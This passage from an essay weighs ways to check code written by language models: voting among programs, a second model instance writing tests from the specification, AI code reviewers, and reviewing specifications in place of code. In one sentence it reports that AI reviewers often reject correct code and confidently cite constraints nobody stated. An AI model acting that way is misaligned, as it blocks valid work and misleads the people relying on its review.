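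Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and any sensible team would have replaced it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, since a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. But the problems had precise specifications, and the most common mistake in the missile programs was geometrical, so neither study shows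 how often models misread a requirement in the same way.

Sion and April (2026) give the best reply to the worry in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write tests for them. A second instance of the same model, in a fresh conversation, wrote its own tests from the specification before it saw the code, then added more afterwards. Its tests detected 95% of 46 planted faults on average, compared with 85% for the builder's. GPT-5.5's tests in the same role also detected 85%, so a different model wasn't automatically a better checker, though GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this job.

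The second instance also asked about two points that the researchers had deliberately left open in one specification. It did so in most runs when it read the specification first, and never when it saw the code from the start. A team that wants a second opinion on a request should therefore get it before showing the reviewer any code. But the builder's programs were all correct, so it is still unknown how often the second instance would repeat a builder's misreading.

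Zietsman points out that even a very different model has nothing to compare the code with if nobody has written down what the client wants. In every run, all four of his reviewers missed code that broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers also often reject correct code and confidently cite constraints that nobody stated. A reviewing agent is therefore more useful for raising questions about the requirements than for answering them.

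### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) goes further, arguing that when code is easy to produce, people should review the specification and treat the code as disposable. Monperrus had Claude Code build a simple coding agent from a 926-word specification. The new agent then built another version of itself from the same text, and Monperrus checked both by hand. An engineer can read the specification in five minutes, but reading the code would take much longer.

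This changes little for the shop owner, who could never read the code anyway, but it is a big change for developers, and the experiment is weak support for it. Monperrus acknowledges that the specification was simple and that only recent models can do this. Coding agents are also probably well covered in the models' training data, so the models could fill many gaps in the specification correctly. They would have had more trouble with the shop's unwritten rules.

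Monperrus suggests finding ambiguities by giving the specification to two independent models and comparing how the results behave. Any difference is worth investigating, but agreement is weak evidence if the models share mistakes. Sion and April would have a person approve a list of what the software must demonstrably do before release, then look at the evidence for each item, though their experiment didn't include such a list. Their proposal is a sensible compromise, because an agent can understand a requirement and still build it wrongly, as some did in SWE-Clar.

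Disposable code also brings back the problem of unstated requirements. Monperrus advises treating any behaviour the specification doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. Suppose the first version of the reminder program happens to send its emails at 9 a.m., and the shop's staff get used to having someone at the phone by then, but nobody writes this down. The next version, built from the same specification, could send the emails at 3 a.m. and still pass every review.
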